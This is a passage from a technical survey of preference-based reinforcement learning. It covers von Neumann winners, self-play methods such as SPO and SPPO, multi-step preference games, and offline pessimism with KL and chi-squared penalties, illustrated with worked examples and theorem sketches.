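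For small environments, Wang and colleagues convert the mixture into a single Markov policy. They run the mixture for N episodes, count how often it takes each action in each state at each step, and use those frequencies as the new policy's probabilities. If N is large enough, this at most doubles the duality gap. Their lemma gives N of order SA/ε², but the proof requires the error at each of the H steps to be at most ε/(2H), which takes about H²SA/ε² episodes. Even so, the conversion needs fewer episodes than finding the mixture.

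### Preferences over whole trajectories

A rater may care about how the robot cleaned the kitchen, not just the result. For such preferences, Wang and colleagues adapt the optimistic likelihood method behind P-OMLE. The learner starts with a set of candidate environment models and a set of candidate preference functions, which must include the true ones. It then repeats four steps:

1. Among all policies and all plausible candidates, find the policy whose worst-case win rate looks highest.
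2. Find the opponent and the plausible candidates for which that policy's win rate looks lowest.
3. Run both policies and ask a rater to compare the two trajectories. Run any additional policies needed to learn about the environment.
4. Drop the candidates that no longer fit the data well, as in P-OMLE.

The learner chooses the first policy using an optimistic prediction of how well it can do, and the opponent using an optimistic prediction of how badly it can make that policy do. If the true candidates are still in the set, the first policy's real shortfall is at most the difference between these two predictions. When the difference is large, at least one prediction must be wrong about the two policies the learner is about to run. The new data are therefore informative, so large differences cannot continue for long.

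Theorem 13 makes this precise. For a wide range of environments, the method finds an ε-approximate winner with a number of episodes of order

(d_P × |Π_exp| × ln|𝒫| + d_M × ln|ℳ|)/ε².

Here 𝒫 is the set of candidate environment models and ℳ is the set of candidate preference functions. The numbers d_P and d_M measure how hard it is to generalise within each set, and |Π_exp| is the number of exploration policies per round. The output is again a uniform mixture, but of the optimistic policies from every round.

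The bound is useful only if the preferences have some structure. If they depended on a few known features of the two trajectories, d_M could be small. But if any pair of trajectories could have any win rate, comparing one pair would not help predict the results for others, and d_M would grow with the number of pairs. The method also needs to collect new comparisons, so it does not address learning the game from a fixed dataset.

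Theorem 13 bounds the number of episodes but not the computation. The first step of the method searches over all policies and all plausible candidates, and evaluating each combination requires finding the opponent that does best against that policy. Policies may depend on the whole history, so even a small environment can have an enormous number of them. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm for the same goal, by Xiaoyu Chen and coauthors (2022), as computationally inefficient even in small environments. They claim computational efficiency for their own approach only when preferences depend on the final state.

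### Preferences at every step

Later researchers have disagreed about whether raters should compare complete conversations or judge each turn. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) argues for comparing complete conversations. If a chatbot lacks the information to answer well, asking a question may be better than answering at once, but a rater cannot know this before seeing how the conversation continues.

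Their formulation compares the final states of two conversations that begin with the same prompt. It adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which makes the equilibrium unique. To judge an action mid-conversation, the learner estimates how often the finished conversation would beat one the opponent started from the original prompt. The opponent starts there rather than from the same intermediate state because a good policy must also beat policies that would never have reached that state.

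In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025), raters instead compare the two conversations after every turn, and a player's payoff is the sum of its win probabilities over all H turns. More frequent feedback makes it easier to find which turn or reasoning step went wrong, but it can also change which policy wins. Suppose a chatbot that opens with a question wins 20% of comparisons after the first turn and 75% after the second. Raters usually prefer its finished conversation, but it loses the game with turn-by-turn payoffs because its total of 0.95 is below the tie value of 1.

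As in the two-copy game, each player sees only its own conversation. Wu and colleagues handle this restriction with occupancy measures, which give how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The expected payoff at each turn is linear in each player's occupancy measure, so the players can optimise these measures directly without seeing each other's states.

One of their algorithms, MPO, needs on the order of H⁴/ε² policy updates. Another, OMPO, uses the two most recent opponents to anticipate the next one and needs about H/ε updates, so halving ε doubles the number of updates instead of quadrupling it. In ten small simulated environments, OMPO came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while MPO needed about 2,000. These results count updates with exact preference probabilities, so they do not measure how many human comparisons the algorithms would need. The guarantees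 apply to a policy whose occupancy measure is the average over all the updates.

Wu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on multi-turn conversations, with a small preference model in place of raters. OMPO raised the average score, assigned by another language model on a ten-point scale, from 6.22 to 6.78, while the best competing method reached 6.58. In these tests, the algorithms estimated an answer's value from the preference at the current turn alone. Using the rest of the conversation gave a similar final win rate, so the experiment provides little evidence about long-term planning.

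Colaço Carr and colleagues study tasks that continue indefinitely. In their "Markov decision contest", a preference compares two state-action pairs, and a policy's payoff is its average margin over pairs drawn at random from its own and the opponent's long-run behaviour. They prove that some optimal policy uses only the current state, even if opponents can use the full history, and that an exact solution can be found in polynomial time.

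The second result is surprising because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. But occupancy measures are exactly the frequencies that satisfy a small set of linear equations requiring the flow into each state to equal the flow out. If one player's frequencies are fixed, finding the opponent's best reply is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. Replacing that program with its dual combines both players' problems into a single linear program, which in this example has only 121 variables and 221 constraints.

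For larger problems, they propose an iterative method, Hedged Policy Iteration, whose gap shrinks as 1/√K after K iterations. It also averages over iterations, but it averages occupancy measures and then finds the one policy that produces the average, so there is no need to store a mixture of policies or choose between them at run time.

These advantages depend on restrictive assumptions. The preferences cannot depend on the order of events, such as whether the robot washed the dishes before putting them away, unless the state records that order. The environment must also be "unichain", meaning every fixed deterministic policy eventually settles into the same group of recurring states wherever it starts. This rules out environments with two separate dead ends.

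Colaço Carr and colleagues compared their method with Swamy and colleagues' self-play algorithm on 13 simulated robot tasks lasting up to 2,048 steps. Two of the tasks used intransitive preferences, including one that favoured whichever walking robot was better on two of three features. In 12 tasks, the confidence interval for the new method's learning efficiency was above the older method's or overlapped with it. Because this count includes overlaps, which are not evidence of improvement, it does not by itself show how often the new method was better.

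## Self-play with a reward that changes as the learner improves

The two-copy game needs two learners, and each one's rewards change as the other learns. Wang and colleagues left open whether a single learner could find a von Neumann winner by solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Swamy and colleagues proved that one learner is enough if it plays against itself, but its reward then changes whenever its policy does.

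### Why one fixed reward is not enough

In a one-step problem, a policy's expected reward is an average of the rewards of its responses, so always giving a response with the highest reward is optimal, whatever the rewards are. But in the earlier cycle, where a beats b by a margin of 0.5, b beats c by 0.3 and c beats a by 0.2, the only von Neumann winner gives a, b and c with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%. This policy maximises expected reward only if all three rewards are equal, and then every other policy also maximises it, including always giving c, which has a duality gap of 0.6.

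One could build a larger artificial problem in which each action is a whole randomised policy and its reward is that policy's lowest win rate against any opponent. But calculating that reward means finding the best opponent against the policy, which is a large part of the original problem.

A KL penalty changes the argument because it can make a random policy the unique optimum. If the learner maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, the best policy is

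π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use the same formula in reverse to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant.

Substituting the von Neumann winner for π gives a fixed reward whose best policy is the winner. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the rewards of a, b and c are −0.011, −0.051 and 0.041. But calculating these rewards requires the winner's probabilities, which the learner is trying to find. The rewards also have to be very accurate, since an error of 0.1 in one of them would change that response's odds relative to the others by a factor of 2.7.

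Fitting a reward to comparisons does not generally produce these values. To prove this, Swamy and colleagues use a cycle in which a beats b 70% of the time, b always beats c, and c always beats a. The winner gives a and b 5/12 of the time each and c 1/6 of the time. If every pair is equally common in the data, a Bradley–Terry model gives b the highest reward and a the lowest, because it ranks responses by their average win rates. With a uniform reference policy, the trained policy then gives c more often than a at every penalty weight, while the winner gives a two and a half times as often as c. (The published proof assigns a and c equal rewards, which is not the best fit, but its conclusion is correct.)

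### One learner against itself

In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), the reward in round t is

r_t(y) = the average of ℓ(y, y′) over responses y′ drawn from the current policy π_t.

This is the win-rate reward on the signed scale, with the learner's own policy as the opponent.

To see why a second learner is unnecessary, suppose two copies of the same learning algorithm play each other, starting from the same policy. They remain identical, by induction:

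1. In round 1, the two policies are the same by assumption.
2. Suppose they are the same in round t. The first learner's reward for y is the average of ℓ(y, y′), with y′ drawn from the second learner's policy. The second learner's reward for y is the average of −ℓ(y′, y), with y′ drawn from the first learner's policy. Swapping two responses flips the sign of ℓ, so −ℓ(y′, y) = ℓ(y, y′). Since the policies are the same, both learners receive the same reward for every response.
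3. The algorithms now have identical histories, so they choose the same policy for round t + 1. If the algorithm makes random choices, the two copies can share their random numbers.

A single learner can therefore play both sides. The guarantee for this method, Theorem 2.3, follows from the definition of regret. Any policy ties with itself, so the learner's expected reward is zero in every round. If its regret over T rounds is at most Reg(T), no fixed policy could have earned more than Reg(T) in total against π₁, …, π_T. Let π̄ be the policy that picks one of these T policies uniformly at random. A fixed policy's margin against π̄ is its total reward divided by T, which is at most Reg(T)/T. The duality gap of π̄ is twice the largest such margin, so it is at most 2Reg(T)/T.

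The theorem works with any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero. For problems with H steps and A actions, Swamy and colleagues use Hedge, which weights each option exponentially by its total past reward. They run a separate copy for every possible history, so raters can judge whole trajectories, not just final states. Corollary 2.6 bounds the gap after T updates by 8H√(ln A/T). With 10 steps and 5 actions, about 260,000 updates guarantee a win rate of at least 45% against every opponent.

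However, this counts updates, not comparisons or computing time. An environment with 20 states has 2 × 10¹⁹ possible histories before the last action, and each update must cover all of them with exact win rates. Swamy and colleagues also analyse a learner that sees only one comparison per round. For a finite set of policies, its gap still shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

Convergence is faster if there is a clear winner. Suppose one policy beats every other by a margin of more than Δ, and no margin between the others exceeds Δ. With N policies, the gap then shrinks roughly as N ln T/(ΔT), so halving it takes a little over twice as many rounds instead of four times as many. The condition on the other policies is restrictive and excludes the earlier example, in which y₁ beats both alternatives 51% of the time but y₂ always beats y₃.

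### Circling policies

As with two learners, the guarantee covers only the mixture π̄, not the latest policy. The table shows Hedge starting from a uniform policy in the cycle with margins of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In each round, Hedge multiplies the probability of each response by exp(2r_t(y)) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Round | Policy (a, b, c) | Rewards (a, b, c) | Gap of policy | Average policy so far | Gap of average |
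|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.10, −0.07, −0.03 | 0.20 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 40%, 29%, 31% | 0.08, −0.11, −0.01 | 0.17 | 37%, 31%, 32% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 47%, 23%, 30% | 0.05, −0.14, 0.03 | 0.11 | 40%, 28%, 31% | 0.16 |
| 13 | 14%, 8%, 78% | −0.12, 0.16, 0.00 | 0.33 | 38%, 12%, 50% | 0.08 |
| 22 | 28%, 55%, 16% | 0.24, −0.09, −0.11 | 0.49 | 27%, 23%, 50% | 0.03 |

At first, a has the highest reward, so the learner gives it more often. By round 3, a is common enough that c, the only response that beats it, also has a positive reward. By round 13, c makes up most of the policy, which raises b's reward. As b becomes more common, a's reward rises again. After 22 rounds, the latest policy is worse than the uniform policy it started from, but the average policy is close to the winner's 30%, 20% and 50%.

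The averages improve because Hedge's probabilities depend on total past rewards. Over T rounds, the log-odds between two responses change in proportion to the difference between their total rewards, and therefore to the difference between their margins against the average policy. If the policy returned exactly to its starting point, the log-odds would be unchanged, so every response would have the same margin against the average. That margin would be zero, because the average ties with itself. No response would then beat the average over a complete circle, so that average would be a von Neumann winner.

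With a fixed step size, the circles gradually widen and the policy does not return exactly to its starting point, so longer runs need smaller steps.

### Experiments with simulated raters

Swamy and colleagues tested a simpler version of SPO. It compares each new trajectory with a queue of recent ones, usually 10 to 100, and uses the new trajectory's average score as its reward. It divides this reward equally among the trajectory's steps, which leaves the total and therefore the best policy unchanged. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy. This version returns the single policy that performs best on validation data, so the theorem's guarantee for the mixture does not cover its output.

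The experiments compared SPO with a reward model that also received new comparisons throughout training. The first test used three groups of simulated raters, of varying sizes, whose preferences formed a cycle over three options. After 50 million steps, SPO's average choices almost exactly matched the von Neumann winner. The policy trained on a reward model usually settled on a single option, even though the researchers had given it a stronger incentive to randomise. Updating the reward model more often, which in theory should make it behave more like SPO, made training unstable.

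The second test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. Raters preferred trajectories that ended farther from the centre, up to a distance of 10. They also preferred a final position within the 45-degree slice just ahead of the other robot's, so any direction lost to one slightly farther round. By symmetry, the winner should choose all directions equally often. During training, the robot's final position repeatedly moved around a circle with a radius of about 10. As in the table, the average was close to the winner, but each policy was easy to beat by aiming slightly ahead of it.

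In other tasks, a hidden reward determined the preferences. When raters always chose the trajectory with the higher reward, SPO learned as quickly as the reward model or faster. It used about 1 million comparisons, against 2.5 million for the reward model, although the researchers did not try to minimise either number. When they randomly reversed some answers, SPO did about as well in some environments and noticeably worse in others. A reward model averages out random errors across similar trajectories, while SPO uses each noisy result directly. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model might remove this disadvantage, but did not test one.

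SPO did better than the reward model on a task where raters wanted the highest total reward, provided that the last quarter of the episode earned no more than a fixed limit. A robot that behaved the same way throughout could earn at most four times the limit, so earning more required slowing down near the end. SPO consistently earned more than that, while the reward model often did not. But the reward model scored individual steps, so it could not directly represent a rule about the last quarter. A model that scored whole trajectories might have done better, so this result is weaker evidence against hidden rewards than the cyclic tests are.

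### Adapting the update to language models

A language model has too many possible responses to update each probability separately. Training it also requires at least two responses to the same prompt, because a queue of answers to other prompts would not provide meaningful comparisons. In this setting, Hedge's update is

ln(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = ηr_t(y) − ln Z,

where η is the step size. Calculating Z exactly would require the reward of every possible response.

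REBEL removes Z by subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another. It then fits the new policy by least squares so that the difference between the two log-ratios matches η times the difference between the two rewards. For general preferences, the rewards are win rates against the current policy. If the average squared error of each fit is at most ε, Gao and colleagues bound the gap by a constant times √(1/T) + √(Cε), where C is the largest ratio of any policy's probability of giving a response to the sampling distribution's probability of giving it. When a reward exists, their bound depends on this ratio only for the policy they compare against. Their experiments used rewards, so they did not test the method on cyclic preferences.

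*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPPO, which was developed independently of SPO despite the similar name. SPPO uses win rates between 0 and 1 as rewards and replaces ln Z with η/2, a reasonable approximation for small steps because the current policy beats itself half the time. When η = 1, a response that wins 60% of comparisons should then become about 10% more likely, and one that wins half of them should keep the same probability. REBEL would require only that the first response become about 10% more likely relative to the second, so both could become less likely. SPPO avoids this problem, but its targets are approximate.

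SPPO used 60,000 prompts and a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which reached a length-corrected win rate of 28.5% against GPT-4 Turbo. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with SPPO reached 38.8%. Both improved on the original models by more than 11 percentage points. Because the opponent was fixed, these tests do not measure how close the policies were to a von Neumann winner.

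### Making the latest policy converge

Developers usually want to deploy the latest model, not store every earlier version and choose among them at random. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) shows how to turn a method whose average converges into one whose latest policy converges. The learner plays the running average of the policies that the original algorithm produces. Win rates against this average are averages of the win rates against each policy, so the learner can recover the win rates against the newest policy by subtraction and pass them back to the algorithm. With d responses and exact win rates, the latest policy's error after T rounds shrinks as (ln d)/T.

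The subtraction can greatly magnify errors in the measured win rates. In round 1,000, the newest policy makes up only a thousandth of the average, so the calculation multiplies any error by about 1,000.

This helps explain why guarantees for the latest policy are weaker when a learner sees only individual outcomes. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) proves a rate of T^(−1/4) for a broad class of games, so halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times for an average that converges as 1/√T. The first such result for games with finitely many options, from 2023, had a rate of T^(−1/8), at which halving the error takes 256 times as many rounds. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) studies learners that also observe the opponent's action,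 as in self-play on preferences, where the learner generates both responses.

A KL penalty also makes the latest policy converge under suitable step sizes, but to the equilibrium of the penalized game rather than the original one. At that equilibrium, an opponent π can win at most ½ + β × KL(π, π_ref) of the time. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in a million attempts. An opponent that always gave this response could win up to 64% of the time with β = 0.01, while with β = 0.1 the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee. A strong guarantee against unusual responses therefore requires a small penalty. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) instead studies convergence without a penalty, with the error shrinking by a constant factor each round.

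### Finding the responses that matter

Most of these convergence results assume that the learner can obtain the win rates it needs, but in practice it learns about a response only by generating it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary self-play can miss important responses for a very long time.

They study INPO, which updates a language model directly from comparisons between its own responses. For one game, they prove that the policy's gap can stay above a constant for a number of rounds that grows as e^(1/(4β)). With β = 0.01 and 100 samples per round, there is at least a 95% chance that the gap stays above that constant for about 9 million rounds. With β = 0.1, the same formula gives no useful lower bound. So small penalties, which make the equilibrium hard to beat, can also make finding it take much longer.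 Li and Yan found similar exponential delays for hidden rewards, but here the learner has to find both good responses of its own and responses that a strong opponent might use.

Nan and colleagues' solution, ENPO, trains a separate explorer policy to generate responses from parts of the game that the data cover poorly. Raters compare these with responses from the learner's earlier policies. An extra training term favours the learner's recent responses, which keeps exploration from making the updates unstable. The number of samples needed no longer grows exponentially in 1/β, and ENPO does not need to fit a preference model or solve a game in every round. The proof assumes a finite set of policies that contains nearly all the ideal updates. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a practical version of ENPO did better than the other methods on several benchmarks.

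With additional computation, another version achieves regret that grows only as ln T. But papers in this area define regret differently. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) distinguishes four definitions, depending on whether regret counts one player's policy or both, and whether the comparison is with the equilibrium or the best possible opponent. The choice of comparison can matter a great deal. In the three-response cycle without a penalty, every policy ties with the von Neumann winner and so has no regret relative to it, even though always giving c loses to b 65% of the time.

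### What self-play reduces the problem to

Self-play only partly answers Wang and colleagues' question. It needs one learner and one copy of the environment, but that learner has to solve a sequence of reward problems that depend on its own policies. An algorithm can solve each problem perfectly and still fail. For example, a learner that always switched to the best response to its previous policy would cycle through the three responses forever, and the average of its policies would approach the uniform policy, which has a gap of 0.2.

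The algorithm therefore needs low regret when rewards keep changing, as the two-learner method does. Hedge has this property in small problems. Swamy and colleagues justify standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms as approximations to the multi-step version of Hedge, but the regret guarantee does not extend to large neural networks.

Self-play also needs new preference labels after every policy update. The preference-to-reward interface can store a trajectory's label indefinitely because the hidden reward does not change, but a label in self-play is a win rate against the current policy, so it becomes out of date when the policy changes. However, raters do not have to respond after every trajectory. Swamy and colleagues note that the learner can keep its policy fixed while raters judge a batch of comparisons, and the average regret still goes to zero if the batch size grows more slowly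 than √T.

A learned preference model can supply the win rates instead. If its error on the signed scale is at most ε for every pair of responses, an exact winner under the model has a true duality gap of at most 2ε. But self-play can produce responses that are rare in the model's training data, where its errors may be much larger. The usual remedy is pessimism, which evaluates each player by its least favourable estimates, but this breaks the sign symmetry that makes a single learner sufficient.

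## Pessimism and coverage when a scalar reward exists

When raters' choices reflect a hidden reward, pessimism works with comparisons much as it does with numerical scores. The data need to cover only one good policy for the learner to do at least nearly as well as that policy. The proofs show which properties of a hidden reward make this possible.

### Keeping every plausible reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied pessimism for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to general classes of reward functions, including rewards that depend on a whole trajectory. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, has three steps:

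1. Find the reward function under which the recorded comparisons are most likely.
2. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of that maximum.
3. For each policy, calculate its expected reward minus that of a fixed baseline policy, using whichever remaining reward function makes this difference smallest. Choose the policy with the highest result.

Jiang and Xie's argument for scored responses then applies, with a policy's advantage over the baseline replacing a response's reward. If the true reward function is still in the set, the loss relative to any target policy π* depends only on the uncertainty about π*'s advantage over the baseline.

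Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which using only the best-fitting reward gives an expected loss of at least 0.1, however large the number of comparisons n. On the same problem, the loss of their pessimistic method shrinks as 1/√n.

### Coverage of reward differences

A comparison gives information only about the difference between two rewards, so a response can appear often in the data and still be poorly covered. Suppose half the records compare a with b and the other half c with d. With enough records, the learner knows how much better a is than b and how much better c is than d, but not whether a is better than c.

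FREEHAND's choice here depends on the baseline. Suppose a beats b by the same amount of reward as c beats d. If the baseline always gives b, FREEHAND chooses a, because a's advantage over b is certain, while c's advantage over b could be negative. If the baseline always gives d, FREEHAND chooses c. If the baseline gives all four responses equally often, FREEHAND chooses a and c half the time each, because the unknown gap between the two pairs then cancels out.

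Without a baseline, the guarantee can become useless even when the data are sufficient to choose the better response. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0). These could be two polite answers, of which only the first is accurate. Comparing them shows how much accuracy is worth but not politeness, since both answers are polite. The uncertainty about the first answer's total reward can therefore be arbitrarily large. Subtracting the second answer's features as a baseline removes politeness and leaves only accuracy, whose value the comparisons measure.

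A baseline also provides a safety guarantee. Its advantage over itself is zero under every reward function, so the chosen policy's worst-case advantage is at least zero. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the policy that generated the data as the baseline. With high probability, the learned policy is then no worse than that policy.

Their measure of coverage takes each candidate reward function and divides two errors. The first is its average error on the reward difference between the target and the baseline. The second is its root-mean-square error on the pairs in the dataset. The largest such ratio, C_r, shows how much an error that is small on the data can grow when the learner evaluates the target. FREEHAND comes within ε of the target after about

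C_r² κ² ln N / ε²

comparisons, where N measures the size of the reward class and κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the link function.

With the data policy as the baseline, C_r² is at most the usual concentrability coefficient and can be much smaller. For example, if a few features determine the reward, the learner can estimate their weights from common responses and apply them to rare ones.

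Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that step 3 is computationally hard in general, because it searches over all policies and all plausible rewards at once.

### Replacing the search with a penalty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* avoids this search by penalising policies that the data cover poorly. It measures coverage by

C(π) = the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from π.

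This coefficient is an average ratio, while the usual one is the largest ratio. The average equals 1 if π is the data policy, and up to constants it is the χ²-divergence between the two policies.

The central lemma shows how errors in a fitted reward carry over to a new policy. Let e be the fitted reward's error on the difference between two responses, and let ε be the root-mean-square of e when both responses come from π_ref. If the first response comes from π instead, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

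average of |e| under π = average of (π/π_ref)|e| under π_ref ≤ ε√C(π).

A policy with C(π) = 4 can therefore at most double the error.

Suppose the learner chooses the policy π̂ that maximises the fitted reward minus βC(π). Let A(π) be a policy's true advantage over π_ref in expected reward, and Â(π) its advantage under the fitted reward. By the lemma, the two differ by at most ε√C(π). The guarantee follows in three steps:

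1. The fitted reward may underrate π* and overrate π̂, so A(π*) − A(π̂) ≤ Â(π*) − Â(π̂) + ε√C(π*) + ε√C(π̂).
2. Because π̂ maximises the penalised objective, Â(π*) − Â(π̂) ≤ βC(π*) − βC(π̂).
3. After adding these, the only terms that involve π̂ are ε√C(π̂) − βC(π̂). Their sum is at most ε²/(4β), whatever π̂ is.

The loss is therefore at most

ε√C(π*) + βC(π*) + ε²/(4β).

The second term is bias, which grows with β because a heavy penalty keeps the learned policy close to the data policy even when a better policy is available. The third is overoptimization, the loss from exploiting errors in the fitted reward, which grows as β shrinks. Setting β = ε/(2√C(π*)) balances them and gives a total of 2ε√C(π*). This total depends on the coverage of the target policy π*, not of the learned policy.

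This choice of β requires knowing C(π*), and the paper gives no method for choosing the best β from data. If β is proportional to ε, the guarantee holds for every target at once, but the bound grows with C(π*) rather than with its square root.

The paper's practical algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. DPO treats β ln z, where z = π/π_ref, as the reward that a policy implies, and fits this to the comparisons. χPO replaces ln z with z + ln z, which corresponds to adding a χ² penalty to the usual KL penalty. The χ² penalty provides the pessimism, and the KL penalty keeps every probability positive, which the formula for the implied reward requires.

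### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Zhu and colleagues suggested that their theory helps justify the usual practice of keeping a language model close to its original policy during training. But the KL divergence grows too slowly to track how unreliable the fitted reward has become. Suppose π_ref gives a certain response one time in a million, and a new policy gives it 10% of the time. The KL divergence is only about 1.06, while C(π) is about 10,000, so the fitted reward's average error under the new policy could be 100 times as large as on the data.

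An example from the paper shows the effect on training. Suppose the data consists of 100 comparisons, with both responses in each drawn from π_ref, and there are only two candidate reward functions. One assigns a reward of 1 to b and 0 to c, and the other does the reverse. Both assign 0.5 to a and 0 to d. There is about a 13% chance that neither b nor c appears in the data. Both functions then fit equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. The table shows the resulting policies with β = 0.1.

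| Response | Data policy | True reward | Fitted reward | Policy with KL penalty | Policy with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 97.8% |
| b | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | 0.0% | 0% |
| c | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 59.6% | 2.2% |
| d | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 0% |

No method could reliably find b from these data, but a learner should be able to match the policy that always gives a, which earns 0.5. The χ² policy earns 0.49 and the KL policy earns 0.20. A heavier KL penalty, with β at about 0.22, would raise the KL policy's reward to 0.42, but the paper gives a more elaborate construction in which no value of β works well for DPO.

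In an experiment on summarising online posts, a language model judged summaries from trained 1-billion-parameter models against a baseline. With a standard penalty and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With a penalty one tenth as large, χPO won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. χPO's advantage was therefore greatest where DPO overoptimized most, but the evidence comes from one dataset and one small model.

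### The exponential factor

The bound 2ε√C(π*) is useful only if ε is small. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the bound on ε for χPO is of order

V e^(2R_max) √(ln(|Π|/δ)/n),

where R_max is the width of the reward range, V limits the differences between implied rewards, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the permitted probability of failure. To reach a given loss, the number of comparisons must grow as e^(4R_max), apart from the factor V². This is about 55 when R_max is 1 but 485 million when R_max is 5.

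As in online learning, the exponential factor comes from the flat part of the logistic curve. In Zhan and colleagues' bound for FREEHAND, the corresponding factor κ² is about 26 when the reward range is 1 and 23,000 when it is 5. The FREEHAND and χPO bounds appear to differ because FREEHAND's analysis uses the curve's slope at reward differences up to R_max, while χPO's allows implied differences of up to 2R_max.

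An online learner can escape the flat part by comparing new responses with a better opponent, but an offline learner cannot choose its comparisons. If every good response in the dataset were paired with a poor one, nearly all the outcomes would be certain in advance, and no algorithm could tell the good responses apart without a very large dataset. Ordinary datasets may be easier to learn from than the bounds imply. When both responses are drawn independently from a policy that often answers well, some comparisons are between two good responses and are therefore informative, but a bound based on the smallest slope does not account for them.

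### One label for a whole trajectory

In a problem with many steps, covering whole trajectories is much harder than covering individual actions. Suppose that at each of ten steps, the data policy chooses the target's action half the time. The concentrability coefficient is then 2 at each step but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for the whole trajectory. Zhan and colleagues show that a per-step coefficient of C can grow to C^H over H steps.

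When the data include a reward for every step, ordinary offline methods need only state-action coverage, measured by the coefficient for each action in each state. Zhan and colleagues prove that this coverage can be insufficient when raters compare whole trajectories. In their lower bound, the loss stays above a constant however large the dataset is, even though the hidden reward is a sum of rewards for individual steps.

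A two-step example shows how this can happen. A robot turns left or right at each step. Half the recorded trajectories go left then right, and the others go right then left, perhaps because the dataset combines two policies. Each turn makes up half the data at each step, so the per-step coefficient is at most 2 for every policy. Suppose each right turn earns 1 and each left turn earns 0, or the reverse. In both cases, every recorded trajectory earns 1 in total, so raters have no preference between them. Comparing these trajectories therefore can't show whether the robot should turn right twice or left twice, however many comparisons are collected.

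The problem in this example is that the second turn always depends on the first. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that state-action coverage is enough if both trajectories in each pair come from one Markov policy, which chooses each action using only the current state. They use an inequality from earlier work on errors in per-step rewards. If C is the state-action coefficient of the target policy, then

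(average total error under the target)² ≤ H × C × (average squared total error in the data).

The reason is clearest when each step has only one state. A Markov policy then chooses its action at each step independently, so the variance of the total error is the sum of the variances at each step. Errors at different steps cannot systematically cancel the way they did for the robot. In the ten-step example, the factor is 20 instead of 1,024.

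The same inequality limits Zhan and colleagues' coefficient. If the hidden reward is a sum over steps and a Markov policy generated the trajectories whose coverage they measure, C_r² is at most H × C. This suggests their lower bound depends on correlated data like the robot's, which their assumptions allow but Ren and Xie's rule out.

Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC, alternates between a critic and a policy. The critic chooses a reward function and a value function that fit the comparisons and are consistent with each other, but that make the current policy look as poor as possible relative to the actions in the data. The policy then shifts probability towards actions with high estimated values, using the same exponential update as Hedge. The output is a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. The guarantee requires several conditions:

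- The hidden reward is a sum of per-step rewards between 0 and 1, and raters follow a Bradley–Terry model with a known scale.
- Both trajectories in each pair are independent draws from the same Markov policy, and the data cover every state and action that the target policy uses.
- The class of candidate rewards contains the true one.
- The class of value functions can approximate the value of every policy. It must also satisfy completeness: adding any candidate reward to the expected value of the next state gives a function that is still approximately in the class.

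Under these conditions, the loss shrinks as H²√(C/n), multiplied by constants that describe the link function over total rewards from 0 to H. Ren and Xie treat these constants as fixed, so H² excludes any further growth that a flat link causes in long episodes. They also show that H⁴/ε² trajectories can be necessary when each trajectory has a single numerical score. With a reward at every step, the corresponding lower bound is H³/ε², so replacing H rewards with one total increases the requirement by a factor of H.

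This result is of little use for language models that generate one token at a time. The state is all the text so far, so each response ends in its own state. The state-action coefficient at the last token therefore equals the coefficient for the whole response.

The additive reward also matters. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, such as a proof. Even with deterministic transitions and a state-action coefficient of at most 2, an offline learner may need at least 2^(H−2) labelled trajectories to bring its expected loss below 1/8, where H is the number of steps. For 30 steps, it may need about 268 million, because almost every trajectory fails and a failure does not show which step was wrong.

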